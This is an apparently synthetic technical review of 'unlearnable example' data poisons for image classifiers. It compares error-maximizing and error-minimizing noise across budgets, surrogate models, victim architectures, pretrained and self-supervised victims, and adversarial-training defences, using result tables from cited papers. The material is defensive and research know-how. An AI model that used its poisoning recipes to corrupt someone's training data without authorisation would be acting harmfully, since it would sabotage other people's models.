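Fowl and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 experiment with the budget halved to 4/255, and both poisons weakened. The trained model's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 40.14% with the untargeted poison and from 7.25% to 23.79% with the class-targeted one. The two poisons are nearly equal at 8/255, so the benefit of choosing the wrong class deliberately only becomes visible at the smaller budget. Even at 4/255, the class-targeted poison does nearly as much damage as error-minimizing noise does at 8/255.

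When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues cut the length of the noise from 1 to 0.5 in the AR paper, the victim's accuracy rose from 26.94% to 48.07% with error-minimizing noise and from 16.84% to 25.04% with error-maximizing noise. The smaller budget therefore reduced the damage by about 21 points for error-minimizing noise and about 8 for error-maximizing noise. This is better evidence for the strength of error-maximizing noise than its lead at 8/255, where both poisons already destroy most of the accuracy and leave little room for a difference.

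The error-minimizing loop didn't reach its stopping point with ordinary gradient steps rescaled to a fixed length, so Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the signs of the gradient instead. Signed steps suit a limit on each pixel value better than a limit on the perturbation's overall length, and a better-adapted method might narrow the gap.

### ImageNet

On larger images, the published results for the two families come from experiments that differ in almost every respect. These are the sample-wise results for a ResNet-18:

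| | Error-minimizing | Error-maximizing |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Huang and colleagues | Fowl and colleagues |
| Budget | 16/255 | 8/255 |
| Classes | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy after clean training | 60.42% | 66.56% |
| Accuracy after poisoning | 12.20% | 1.45% class-targeted, 36.63% untargeted |

The last row compares tasks of different difficulty, one with ten times as many classes as the other, so its eightfold gap does not mean that class-targeted noise is eight times as strong. Both poisoned networks score 12 to 15 times what guessing would give. About a fifth of clean accuracy survives error-minimizing noise, while about a fiftieth survives class-targeted noise. By that measure the class-targeted, error-maximizing poison is clearly stronger, even with half the budget.

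But this is only true of the class-targeted version. Untargeted noise leaves more than half of the clean accuracy intact. At 4/255, the victim reaches 45.07% accuracy with untargeted noise, compared with 3.57% with class-targeted noise. Fowl and colleagues suspect that the number of classes explains the difference. An untargeted attack can still push most images into a small group of the 1,000 classes, whereas a class-targeted attack assigns every class its own target. So on ImageNet, the choice between the two error-maximizing versions may matter more than the choice between raising and lowering the loss.

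### What a score below chance means

A network that guessed at random on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would normally score within about half a point of 10%. A score of 6.25% is too low to be chance, so the network must have learned something that leads it to wrong answers.

A below-chance score is good evidence of how the poison works, but not of better protection. A model that recognized every class perfectly but gave each one the name three places further along the list would score 0%, yet anyone who noticed the pattern could repair it by renaming the outputs. Models trained on the class-targeted poison make errors of this kind. When Fowl and colleagues trained a network on dog images perturbed towards "cat", it classified clean cat images as dogs. Someone with a few clean, labeled images could in principle work out the renaming and recover some of the lost accuracy, which would not be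 possible if the model were guessing at random.

For someone who wants their data to be useless, 10% accuracy is a better result than 6%. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* counts accuracy closer to 10% as better, while Fowl and colleagues count lower accuracy as better. Newer methods already reach 10%. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) introduces MI-UE, a poison based on mutual information, and reports 9.98% accuracy for a ResNet-50 trained on it. When poisons are this strong, a difference of a few points in accuracy is weak evidence of which one protects data better. A table of which classes the victim model confuses would be more informative.

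### Stopping early

All the scores so far come from the end of training, but a victim doesn't have to use the final network. Many practitioners save copies during training and keep the one that does best on a held-out validation set, which is called early stopping. This takes almost no extra effort, and a victim may do it without suspecting a poison.

To see how much this helps, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of 25 poisons for 100 epochs and recorded its highest clean test accuracy along the way. Some of their results are as follows:

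| Poison | Form | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximizing, 250 PGD steps | sample-wise | 57.30% | 8.15% |
| Error-maximizing, 250 steps with momentum | sample-wise | 70.20% | 12.36% |
| Error-minimizing | sample-wise | 33.77% | 32.83% |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 33.22% | 19.19% |
| Random noise | class-wise | 66.58% | 11.64% |
| Four squares of random colour | class-wise | 24.51% | 11.45% |

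Measured by the victim's peak accuracy, error-minimizing noise is clearly more damaging. A victim who stops training at epoch 8 gets seven times the final accuracy with the error-maximizing poison, but only about one point more than the final accuracy with sample-wise error-minimizing noise. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. Their error-minimizing noise kept accuracy low throughout training, whereas class-wise error-maximizing noise let it rise to 50% before it fell.

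The damage likely depends on how quickly the network learns the noise. Early in training, a network can reduce its loss by learning what dogs and cats look like or by learning the noise. If the noise is easy to learn, the loss drops quickly, leaving little to drive learning from the pictures. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured this by recording the first epoch at which the training loss fell below 0.5. Networks that reached that point sooner tended to have lower peak accuracy. Error-minimizing noise has an advantage here because it is optimized for low loss on a barely trained surrogate, which roughly resembles a victim network in its first epochs.

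Extra PGD steps don't seem to fix the high peak accuracy of models trained on error-maximizing noise. In the momentum variant, where all the poisons come from a ResNet-18, going from 10 to 250 steps cut final accuracy from 25.27% to 12.36%, but the peak stayed at about 70%. With ordinary PGD, the peak was 45.02% at 100 steps and 57.30% at 250, but the 100-step poison came from a ResNet-50, so this doesn't show that fewer steps are better.

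Sandoval-Segura and colleagues recommend judging poisons by peak accuracy and caution against error-maximizing noise on those grounds. Their argument depends on the victim having clean images for validation, because they find the peak with clean test images. If the victim scraped everything from a platform that poisons all its pictures, the held-out images would carry the noise too, and accuracy on them would probably keep rising as the network learns it. The victim would then keep a late copy of the network, whose accuracy on clean images is close to its final value. Peak accuracy is therefore the most that early stopping could recover, and a victim needs clean labeled images to reach it. Error-minimizing noise is the safer choice against a victim who has such images, but error-maximizing noise usually does more damage if the victim has none.

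## Dependence on the crafting model and on the victim

Error-maximizing and error-minimizing noise are computed using very different information from the surrogate model, and this partly determines whether the noise still works on the victim's network.

### What the surrogate contributes

An error-maximizing poison uses features that the surrogate learned from clean photos, such as faint patterns that tend to appear in photos of cats. The poison works only if the surrogate links patterns to classes in roughly the same way as other networks trained on such photos.

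The surrogate for an error-minimizing poison starts with random weights, so it contains no cat patterns for the noise to use. But every image goes through the same network, so the noise that lowers the loss on one dog image tends to resemble the noise that lowers it on another. As the noise and the surrogate reinforce each other, this shared part becomes a code for the label that has little to do with what dogs look like.

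If this account is right, the two methods need opposite kinds of surrogate. Error-maximizing noise should fail when the surrogate doesn't rely on the faint patterns that ordinary networks use. Error-minimizing noise should weaken when the surrogate already recognizes dogs, because PGD would then exaggerate real dog features, and a victim that learns those features can still recognize clean dogs.

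### Changing the surrogate

Fowl and colleagues made untargeted error-maximizing poisons on five architectures and trained five victim models on each. The last column below is the average over the five victims.

| Surrogate | ResNet-18 victim | VGG19 victim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 10.98% | 7.51% |
| Small ConvNet | 10.05% | 15.43% | 11.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.71% | 17.86% | 11.29% |
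| MobileNetV2 | 12.42% | 21.66% | 14.89% |
| VGG19 | 18.53% | 20.88% | 20.45% |

Every surrogate in the table produces a strong poison. Even the worst one, VGG19, leaves a ResNet-18 victim slightly less accurate than the 19.85% that Fowl and colleagues list for error-minimizing noise. Matching the victim's architecture doesn't seem to help much. A VGG19 victim is about twice as accurate when trained on the poison made on VGG19 as on the one made on ResNet-18. Using a larger surrogate doesn't help either, since the small ConvNet does about as well as ResNet-50.

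The ranking of the surrogates is less certain than it appears in the table. Untargeted poisons vary so much with their starting noise that some of ResNet-18's lead may be due to luck or selection.

The attack fails when the surrogate is adversarially trained. When Fowl and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the ResNet-18 victim reached 81.79% accuracy, and the other four victims reached between 77.70% and 85.58%. Random noise of the same size leaves 90.52%, so the crafted noise did only about nine points more damage. They explain this with earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, who found that images contain features useful for classification but easily disturbed by small changes. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore those features, so an attack on such a network has to use other features, which a budget of 8/255 can barely alter.

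REM, the robust error-minimizing variant, also uses an adversarially trained surrogate, yet *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it leaves a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at 15.18% test accuracy. REM's surrogate trains on the noise as the noise develops, so it can still learn to associate patterns in the noise with particular classes. Those patterns may transfer less well to other networks, since the same noise leaves a VGG-11 at 47.68% and a DenseNet-121 at 41.54%.

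### The same surrogate with both objectives

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the surrogate's training, one can compare both objectives on the same surrogate, as Tao and colleagues did. They trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images, a VGG-16 in their baseline experiments, and used it to make several kinds of noise:

- P1 lowers the loss for a wrong class, which they choose from the true label. This is class-targeted error-maximizing noise.
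- P2 lowers the loss for the true class. This is the hypocritical perturbation.
- P3 and P4 are class-wise versions of P1 and P2, with one pattern for all images of a class.
- P5 is random class-wise noise and needs no surrogate.

With a budget of 8/255 and ordinary training, a ResNet-18 victim reached 15.70% accuracy on P1 and 61.35% on P2, against 94.62% on clean images. These are single runs, but a 46-point gap is too large to attribute to chance. When the surrogate is a frozen network that already recognizes the classes, noise that favours a wrong label is by far the stronger poison. Adversarial training restores the victim's accuracy to between 83% and 87% on P1 to P4.

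The P2 result also shows how much error-minimizing noise gains from its unusual surrogate. P2 and the noise of Huang and colleagues both lower the loss for the true label, but the victim reaches 61.35% accuracy with P2 and only 19.93% with Huang and colleagues' noise.

| | Frozen surrogate, trained on clean images | Surrogate trained alongside the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Noise favours a wrong label | 15.70% | — |
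| Noise favours the true label | 61.35% | 19.93% |

The bottom row combines results from two papers that used different victim training schedules and PGD settings, so the 41-point difference is only approximate. But it fits the reproduction by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, where error-minimizing noise left the victim with 32.83% accuracy. That noise may have come from a surrogate trained on clean images.

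The empty cell would hold noise that raises the loss of a surrogate that keeps training on that noise, which is how Zhang and colleagues define the error-maximizing family in *SoK*. But training a network on noise that keeps raising its loss is adversarial training, and Fowl and colleagues' poison failed when they crafted it with a surrogate trained that way. So this combination would probably be weak too. A poison's strength depends on both the objective and the surrogate's training, since each objective works with one kind of surrogate and does much worse with the other.

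Class-wise noise mostly hides this effect. The victim's accuracy is 9.40% with P3 and 13.58% with P4, a gap of only four points. Giving all images of a class the same helpful pattern, rather than one each, lowers accuracy by nearly 48 points. Random class-wise noise lowers accuracy to 10.12%, so the surrogate doesn't help P4 in this test. A surrogate may still make class-wise noise more dependable. In a separate experiment with a smaller budget, random patterns failed against a DenseNet-121, while patterns computed on a surrogate worked against all the architectures.

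### Why helpful noise from a trained network does less harm

Tao and colleagues model the difference between P1 and P2 mathematically. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The first feature is strong and has mean y. The other d features are weak and have mean ηy, where η is small. The poisoner can shift each feature by 2η. Shifting the weak features against the label changes their mean to −ηy, and shifting them towards the label changes it to 3ηy.

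The best classifier for such data weights each feature by its mean. A victim who trains on the first kind of poison gives the weak features negative weights, which are wrong for clean data. A victim who trains on the second kind gives them weights three times too large, but with the correct sign. With Φ for the normal distribution function and s = dη², the accuracies on clean data are

clean training: Φ( √(1 + s) / σ ),

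error-minimizing shift: Φ( (1 + 3s) / (σ√(1 + 9s)) ),

error-maximizing shift: Φ( (1 − s) / (σ√(1 + s)) ).

For σ = 1 and η = 0.01, the formulas give these values:

| Weak features | Clean training | Error-minimizing shift | Error-maximizing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 92.1% | 89.7% | 50.0% |
| 30,000 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 15.9% |

With σ = 1, the error-minimizing shift lowers the victim's accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, however many weak features there are. In this model, putting too much weight on a real feature reduces accuracy only slightly, while giving it a weight of the wrong sign reduces accuracy a lot.

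The model predicts the order of the effects correctly but not their sizes. P2 lowered the ResNet-18 victim's accuracy by 33 points. The model also shifts every example of a class by the same amount, which makes it closer to P4, and P4 destroyed nearly all the accuracy. A deep network evidently doesn't weight features as this ideal classifier does. Tao and colleagues suggest that networks trained by gradient descent rely on a few simple features and neglect the rest, so a consistent pattern can keep a network from learning the image's other features even when the pattern points to the correct class.

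### How long to train the surrogate

A surrogate can also be somewhere between barely trained and fully trained. Self-ensemble protection (SEP) trains one network on clean images, saves copies of it at several stages, and uses these checkpoints as a group of surrogates. This requires only one training run. The features a network relies on change as it learns, so noise that affects several checkpoints should depend less on the peculiarities of any one of them.

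A victim's network also passes through these stages. If noise made on the final network mostly affects trained networks, this could explain why victims of error-maximizing poisons reach high accuracy early in training and lose it later. Making the noise on early checkpoints might then lower that peak. For error-minimizing noise, training the surrogate longer on clean images probably weakens the poison, because the surrogate becomes more like the one used for P2.

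### Victims with other architectures

Both types of poison, when crafted on a ResNet-18 surrogate, also work against other networks trained from scratch. The figures below are for sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The VGG victim is a VGG-19 for the error-maximizing poisons and the smaller VGG-11 for the error-minimizing one.

| Victim | Error-maximizing, untargeted | Error-maximizing, class-targeted | Error-minimizing |
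|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 7.25% | 19.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16% | 6.22% | 20.25% |
| VGG | 10.98% | 7.03% | 29.00% |

DenseNet-121 is about as vulnerable as the surrogate's own architecture. The VGG networks resist untargeted and error-minimizing noise somewhat better, but not class-targeted noise. At half the budget, the accuracy of the five victims that Fowl and colleagues tested ranges from 33.99% to 52.97% with untargeted noise and only from 20.53% to 28.49% with class-targeted noise. A poisoner who doesn't know the victim's architecture therefore has good reason to choose class-targeted noise.

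VGG-11's resistance to error-minimizing noise varies with the dataset. On SVHN, Huang and colleagues report a test accuracy of 35.91% for VGG-11 and 8.22% for ResNet-18. On their ImageNet subset, VGG-11 scores slightly lower than ResNet-18, at 11.38% against 12.20%.

Weak poisons are much more sensitive to the choice of victim. Noise made with the Carlini-Wagner loss leaves a ResNet-18 at 48.40% accuracy but a GoogLeNet at 19.25%. Single-step noise leaves them at 76.35% and 47.50%. Against GoogLeNet, the Carlini-Wagner noise does about as much damage as error-minimizing noise does against ResNet-18, so testing only on ResNet-18 would make it look mediocre.

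### Noise made on other data

When Huang and colleagues added their class-wise error-minimizing patterns from ImageNet to CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 fell to around 10%.

This is at least as strong as class-wise noise computed on CIFAR-10 itself, which leaves a ResNet-18 at 16.42%. But random class-wise noise also brings a ResNet-18 down to 10–12% by the end of training, so the final score doesn't show that anything specific to ImageNet's classes carried over. The early epochs are more informative, because the victims learned something useful in the first epoch with the ImageNet noise but not with noise made on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues suspect that noise fitted to narrow classes such as "Siamese cat" works less well for a broad class such as "cat".

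The test of sample-wise noise is easier to pass because each pattern stays on the image it was made for, and only the other classes in the dataset change. It adds poisoned "ship" pictures from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 as a new class. The victim reached about 60% accuracy on clean ships early in training but couldn't recognize them by the end. The result is encouraging for people who upload pictures without knowing what a scraper will combine them with, but it doesn't show that a pattern works on a new picture.

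Fowl and colleagues report no such test for error-maximizing noise. In their experiments, the surrogate had always trained on the kind of data they were poisoning.

### Victims with pretrained weights

All the victims so far started from random weights. In practice, developers often download a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and then fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on their own images. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on images with error-minimizing noise. They also repeated the experiment with noise from a pretrained surrogate, to see whether the usual one was to blame. These are the results for a ResNet-18 victim:

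| Dataset | Clean images | Noise from the usual surrogate | Noise from a pretrained surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.10% | 61.82% | 59.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.73% | 55.53% | 45.20% |
| SVHN | 90.96% | 37.55% | 32.33% |

On CIFAR-100, the ordinary noise has almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, the victim keeps nearly three quarters of its clean accuracy, and a VGG-11 keeps over nine tenths (80.90% against 88.39%). The noise works best on SVHN, perhaps because ImageNet features are less useful for recognizing house numbers. A pretrained surrogate makes the noise stronger on all three datasets, but never enough to cancel the advantage the victim gets from pretraining.

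Li and colleagues list an accuracy of 16.42% for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Their from-scratch figures for all four architectures exactly match the class-wise results of Huang and colleagues. Li and colleagues probably took those numbers from the earlier paper and used class-wise noise throughout. If so, pretraining defeats even the form of error-minimizing noise that does more damage to models trained from scratch.

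The fine-tuning recipe could be part of the cause. It uses a low learning rate, and its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 is ten points lower than that of ordinary training from scratch. However, as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the victim's accuracy on poisoned data fell at each step. This suggests the pretrained features themselves protect the victim.

The victim's pretraining dataset also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. On poisoned CIFAR-10, a victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 reaches 48.58% accuracy and one pretrained on SVHN only 28.33%, as expected if related features help. On poisoned CIFAR-100 the order reverses, and a victim pretrained on CIFAR-10 reaches 33.67% while one pretrained on SVHN reaches 62.57%. The last figure is hard to explain, since it is higher than an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 achieves on clean CIFAR-100.

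Some developers freeze part of the pretrained network and train only the rest. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, using CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18, which has four blocks of layers. With error-minimizing noise, a victim that they describe as trained from scratch reached 18.47% accuracy. Accuracy was 42.26% with the last block frozen, 55.48% with the first block frozen, and 64.93% with the first two frozen. They argue that the early layers of a pretrained network respond to the edges and textures of natural images and filter out noise that doesn't resemble them. A victim trained from scratch has no such filter, so its early layers can adapt to the noise.

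Error-maximizing noise could be more or less effective against pretrained victims. It consists of patterns that a network trained on natural images already responds to, so a pretrained filter should let more of it through. But a pretrained victim starts with useful features, like a network at the early peak of its accuracy, when the error-maximizing poison has done little damage. Neither the fine-tuning comparison of Li and colleagues nor the freezing experiment of Wang and colleagues includes an error-maximizing poison, so the ranking from earlier experiments can't be assumed to extend to pretrained victims.

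Some poisons do work on pretrained victims. BAIT, a method by Li and colleagues, searches for a pattern that makes a pretrained network classify pictures of other classes as, say, "dog", and then adds that pattern to the dog pictures. The pattern matches the label, as error-minimizing noise does, but it is strong enough to override what the picture shows. BAIT leaves the ResNet-18 victim with 14.40% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

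### Victims that learn something else

Both main recipes use class labels, but a victim may train without them. In self-supervised learning, a network first learns features from a task that needs no human labels, and a simple classifier then uses those features. Tao and colleagues tested a version in which the network predicts whether a picture has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They aimed the noise at this task, using the angle in place of the class. The victim learned poor features, and a classifier trained on them did badly even though its own training data were clean. The poisons can therefore work without human labels, but in this test the poisoner knew which task the victim would use.

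Contrastive learning is harder to attack. The network receives two altered copies of each picture, for example with different crops and colours, and learns to give them similar outputs while giving different pictures different outputs. A code for "dog" doesn't directly help with this task, because the network also has to distinguish one dog from another. *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously* addresses this by applying contrastive-style alterations to the images while computing the noise. This change strengthens both error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons against contrastive victims, so such an attack is possible with either objective.

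The victim may also train a model for tasks other than classification. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained one network to classify scenes, find key points, estimate depth and divide pictures into regions, using Taskonomy, a dataset with several kinds of annotation for each picture. Error-minimizing noise had little effect on the network. They explain that the noise is tied to classes and to the classification loss, and that codes suited to different tasks interfere with each other. They compared error-minimizing noise only with two methods that need no surrogate, so we can't use these tests to rank the two main families either.

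The noise failed on Taskonomy but worked on face verification. Huang and colleagues poisoned all of WebFace, trained a network on it to identify people, and then used the network's features to decide whether two photographs from another collection showed the same person. They measured the probability that a matching pair is rated more similar than a non-matching pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing. Poisoning lowered it from 0.9975 to 0.5321. The noise may have worked here because the network still trained on the labels that the noise encodes, even though the poison was not made for verification.

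Ye and colleagues also found a difference between the families inside the trained networks. For the weights θₗ of one layer, they measure

max |L(θₗ + v) − L(θₗ)|, the maximum running over all changes v of length at most 0.05,

where L is the training loss and the other layers stay fixed. A low value means that small changes to the layer hardly affect the loss. After training on most of the poisons they tested, including error-minimizing noise, the values were low in most layers. Class-targeted error-maximizing noise was the exception, although it also ruined the victim's test accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude that it is a conventional poisoning attack and doesn't make data truly unlearnable. The measurement can't establish that by itself, since it concerns the training loss and not what the features are good for. But it would make sense if a victim of the error-maximizing poison keeps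 learning features of real objects and attaches them to the wrong names.

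## Adversarial training against each poison

A victim who suspects a poison can use adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbation of each image within a chosen radius. In 2021, Tao and colleagues proved a guarantee for this defence that holds for both error-maximizing and error-minimizing poisons.

### A bound that ignores the noise's direction

Suppose the poisoner moves an image from x to x + δ and changes no pixel value by more than ε. The original x then also lies within ε of the poisoned image. When the victim searches everything within ε of the poisoned image for the highest loss, x is one of the candidates, so the loss on x can't exceed the loss that a perfect search finds. Averaging over all the data gives

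R(F, D) ≤ R_adv(F, D̂; ε),

where D is the distribution of clean images, D̂ the distribution of poisoned ones, R the average loss of the network F, and R_adv its average worst-case loss within radius ε. The victim can't measure the left side without clean images. But adversarial training on the poisoned images lowers the right side, and the left side can never be above it.

The argument depends on the size of δ but not its direction, so it holds whether the noise raised or lowered a surrogate's loss, and even if the poisoner used no surrogate.

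The bound may still be weak. If the loss is the error rate, a network that withstands every perturbation of size ε on half of the poisoned images is guaranteed only to classify at least half of the clean ones correctly. The network also has to withstand perturbations on images it hasn't trained on, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Tao and colleagues suggest that training methods with certified worst cases would give a firmer guarantee.

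The guarantee fails if the victim's radius is smaller than the poisoner's budget. The original image may then lie outside the region that adversarial training searches, and the clean loss can be high even when the adversarial loss is low. If the radius is larger than the budget, the inequality holds but the bound is looser, because the worst-case loss grows with the radius. The network also has to rely on fewer features, because a larger perturbation can disturb more of them.

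In practice, the best radius was smaller than the theorem requires. Tao and colleagues tested different radii with a ResNet-18 and noise of Euclidean length up to 0.5. Clean accuracy peaked at a radius of about 0.25 for both class-targeted error-maximizing noise and hypocritical noise, which lowers a frozen network's loss. The best radius was about 0.4 for the class-wise versions and 0.1 for random class-wise noise.

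The shape of the perturbation region also matters. In a dataset called MNIST-CIFAR, each image has a handwritten digit stacked on a CIFAR-10 picture. Ordinary networks learn only the digit, so randomizing the digits reduces their accuracy to chance. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with the same limit on every pixel, and it failed. Tao and colleagues let the perturbation change the digit completely but not the picture, and the networks then reached about 90% accuracy even with random digits. However, this method required knowing where the misleading feature was, which the victim of a poison usually doesn't know.

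### How the repair differs in a simple model

The previous section's model of strong and weak features also explains how adversarial training affects each poison. In that model, the poisoner shifts the mean of d weak features from η to −η (error-maximizing) or 3η (error-minimizing) and leaves the strong feature's mean at 1.

A linear classifier with weights w has clean accuracy Φ(w·μ / (σ‖w‖)), where μ is the list of clean means and ‖w‖ the length of w. An attacker who can move every feature by r lowers the average score by r times the sum of the absolute weights. The best weights under that attack follow a short rule: shrink each mean in the training data towards zero by r, and stop at zero. For a victim who trains with r = 2η, the rule gives these weights on the weak features:

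| Training data | Weak mean | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | η | η | 0 |
| Error-maximizing poison | −η | −η | 0 |
| Error-minimizing poison | 3η | 3η | η |

Against the error-maximizing poison, adversarial training discards the weak features, whose weights had the wrong sign, and relies on the strong one. Against the error-minimizing poison, it keeps the weak features and brings their weights back from 3η to η, the correct value for clean data. The clean accuracies for σ = 1 and η = 0.01 are as follows:

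| Training | d = 10,000 | d = 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data, ordinary | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Error-maximizing poison, ordinary | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| Error-maximizing poison, adversarial | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Error-minimizing poison, ordinary | 89.7% | 98.4% |
| Error-minimizing poison, adversarial | 92.1% | 98.7% |

As a check on one entry, ordinary training on the error-maximizing poison with 40,000 weak features gives w·μ = 1 − 40,000 × 0.0001 = −3, where the 1 comes from the strong feature and the rest from the weak ones. The length of w is √5, or about 2.24, so accuracy is Φ(−3/2.24) = 9.0%. Adversarial training leaves only the strong feature, so its accuracy is Φ(1) = 84.1% for any d. Tao and colleagues proved that adversarial training beats ordinary training on both poisons whenever η is between 0 and 1/3.

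The model badly underestimates the harm from real error-minimizing noise because it leaves out patterns that mean nothing in clean images. A surrogate can produce these patterns when it is trained alongside the noise.

One could add such patterns to the model as features with mean 0 in clean data and 2η in poisoned data. Ordinary training gives them weight 2η, which adds only noise to the scores on clean images. With enough of these features, accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance level for two classes. By the shrinking rule, adversarial training needs a radius of 2η to remove them completely, but only η to remove the wrong-signed weights that an error-maximizing poison creates. In this extended model, error-minimizing noise therefore survives adversarial training at larger radii than error-maximizing noise.

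### Accuracy at the full radius

Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy under either poison when the training radius equals the poison's budget of 8/255. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tests the original poisons of Fowl and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports a similar test. The table shows clean test accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after adversarial training.

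| Source | Clean data | Error-maximizing | Loss-lowering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues, 2021 | 85.18% | 84.18% | 86.74% (hypocritical) |
| Tao and colleagues, 2022 | 82.17% | 77.35% | 83.67% (error-minimizing) |
| *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* | 85.10% | 82.70% | 84.57% (error-minimizing) |

The error-maximizing poison still lowers accuracy by 1 to 5 points compared with adversarial training on clean data. The loss-lowering poisons reduce it by at most half a point, and in two of the three rows the victim is slightly more accurate than one trained on clean images. The model predicts this gain because adversarial training on clean data discards weak but useful features, and noise that strengthens those features helps the victim retain them.

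The differences are small, but Tao and colleagues found the same order with two other versions of adversarial training. With FAT, which makes the training perturbations gradually harder, accuracy was 86.05% on class-targeted error-maximizing noise, 87.43% on clean data and 88.98% on hypocritical noise. With GAIRAT, which treats individual images differently, the corresponding accuracies were 79.61%, 81.90% and 82.68%. The order reverses for class-wise noise, where ordinary PGD-based adversarial training gives 86.37% on the error-maximizing version and 83.18% on the hypocritical one.

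Adversarial training also helped when Tao and colleagues poisoned the task of predicting a picture's rotation. In one test, it produced slightly better features than ordinary training on clean images did.

For adversarial training to work, the perturbations have to raise the current network's loss. Random noise takes less effort to add but barely helps. When Tao and colleagues trained with random noise from the same 8/255 range, accuracy reached only 17.32% on the class-targeted poison and 63.36% on the hypocritical one, compared with 15.70% and 61.35% without any defence.

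### Smaller training radii

Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, compared the two main poisons at several training radii. Both used a budget of 8/255, and the error-maximizing one was class-targeted. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training radius | Clean data | Error-maximizing | Error-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 22.51% | 13.20% |
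| 1/255 | 93.74% | 92.16% | 22.08% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 90.53% | 71.43% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 89.55% | 87.71% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.02% | 88.62% |

Adversarial training with a radius of 1/255, an eighth of the poison's budget, almost completely defeats the class-targeted poison but hardly affects the error-minimizing one. At 3/255, both poisons have lost nearly all their effect. The extended model predicts that the class-targeted poison fails first, but both poisons fail at much smaller radii than it suggests.

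According to Fu and colleagues, error-minimizing noise fails under adversarial training because it works by bringing the training loss close to zero, and adversarial perturbations raise the loss again. As the radius of these perturbations grows, the loss curve on poisoned data merges with the curve on clean data, which suggests that the network is learning from the images again.

The advantage of error-minimizing noise doesn't extend to the other two datasets. At a radius of 1/255 on CIFAR-100, the victim reached 71.47% with error-minimizing noise and 70.03% with class-targeted noise, against 71.90% with clean data. On a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the figures were 74.88%, 75.14% and 76.20%, in the same order.

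Even on CIFAR-10, *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* reports the opposite order. At a radius of 2/255, accuracy is 22.48% for the error-maximizing poison and 52.81% for the error-minimizing one. Fu and colleagues report 90.53% for their error-maximizing poison at that radius, 68 points higher. The poisons may be different versions, since Fu and colleagues used class-targeted noise and the label AP in the 2026 paper can refer to either kind. At 4/255, both poisons are weak in both papers, with accuracies between 84% and 89%. So it's unclear which family better withstands adversarial training at very small radii, but a victim who can train at 4/255 doesn't need to know which poison was used.

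The same holds for other architectures. At 4/255, Fu and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a wide ResNet on both poisons, and every network came within two points of its accuracy on clean data.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

People usually use adversarial training to protect a finished model from adversarial examples, and a poison might interfere with that protection. Robust accuracy measures the protection as the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker perturbs them. In 2022, Tao and colleagues proved that, in a slightly changed version of their model, adversarial training at radius ε still produces a robust classifier from error-maximizing data but can produce a fragile one from hypocritical data.

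The shrinking rule explains why. The poisoner now shifts the strong feature too, and every shift has size ε. Error-maximizing noise turns each weak mean into η − ε, which adversarial training shrinks to zero if ε is at least η/2. The victim gets the same classifier that adversarial training on clean data would give. Hypocritical noise turns each weak mean into η + ε, which adversarial training shrinks back to η, so the victim gets the classifier that ordinary training on clean data would give. That classifier is accurate but easy to attack.

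Suppose ε = 2η, with σ = 1, η = 0.01 and 40,000 weak features as before. After adversarial training on the error-maximizing data, the victim's model has 84.1% clean accuracy and 83.6% robust accuracy. After adversarial training on the hypocritical data, it has 98.7% clean accuracy and 8.8% robust accuracy, so a victim who looked only at clean accuracy would choose the less robust model.

Tao and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. They made hypocritical noise with a slightly robust surrogate, which they had trained adversarially for ten epochs at a radius of 2/255. They then adversarially trained ResNet-18 victims at 8/255 and attacked the test images with 20-step PGD at the same radius.

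| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.17% | 50.63% |
| Error-maximizing (Fowl and colleagues) | 77.35% | 49.95% |
| Error-minimizing (Huang and colleagues) | 83.67% | 50.74% |
| Hypocritical, slightly robust surrogate | 88.07% | 37.61% |

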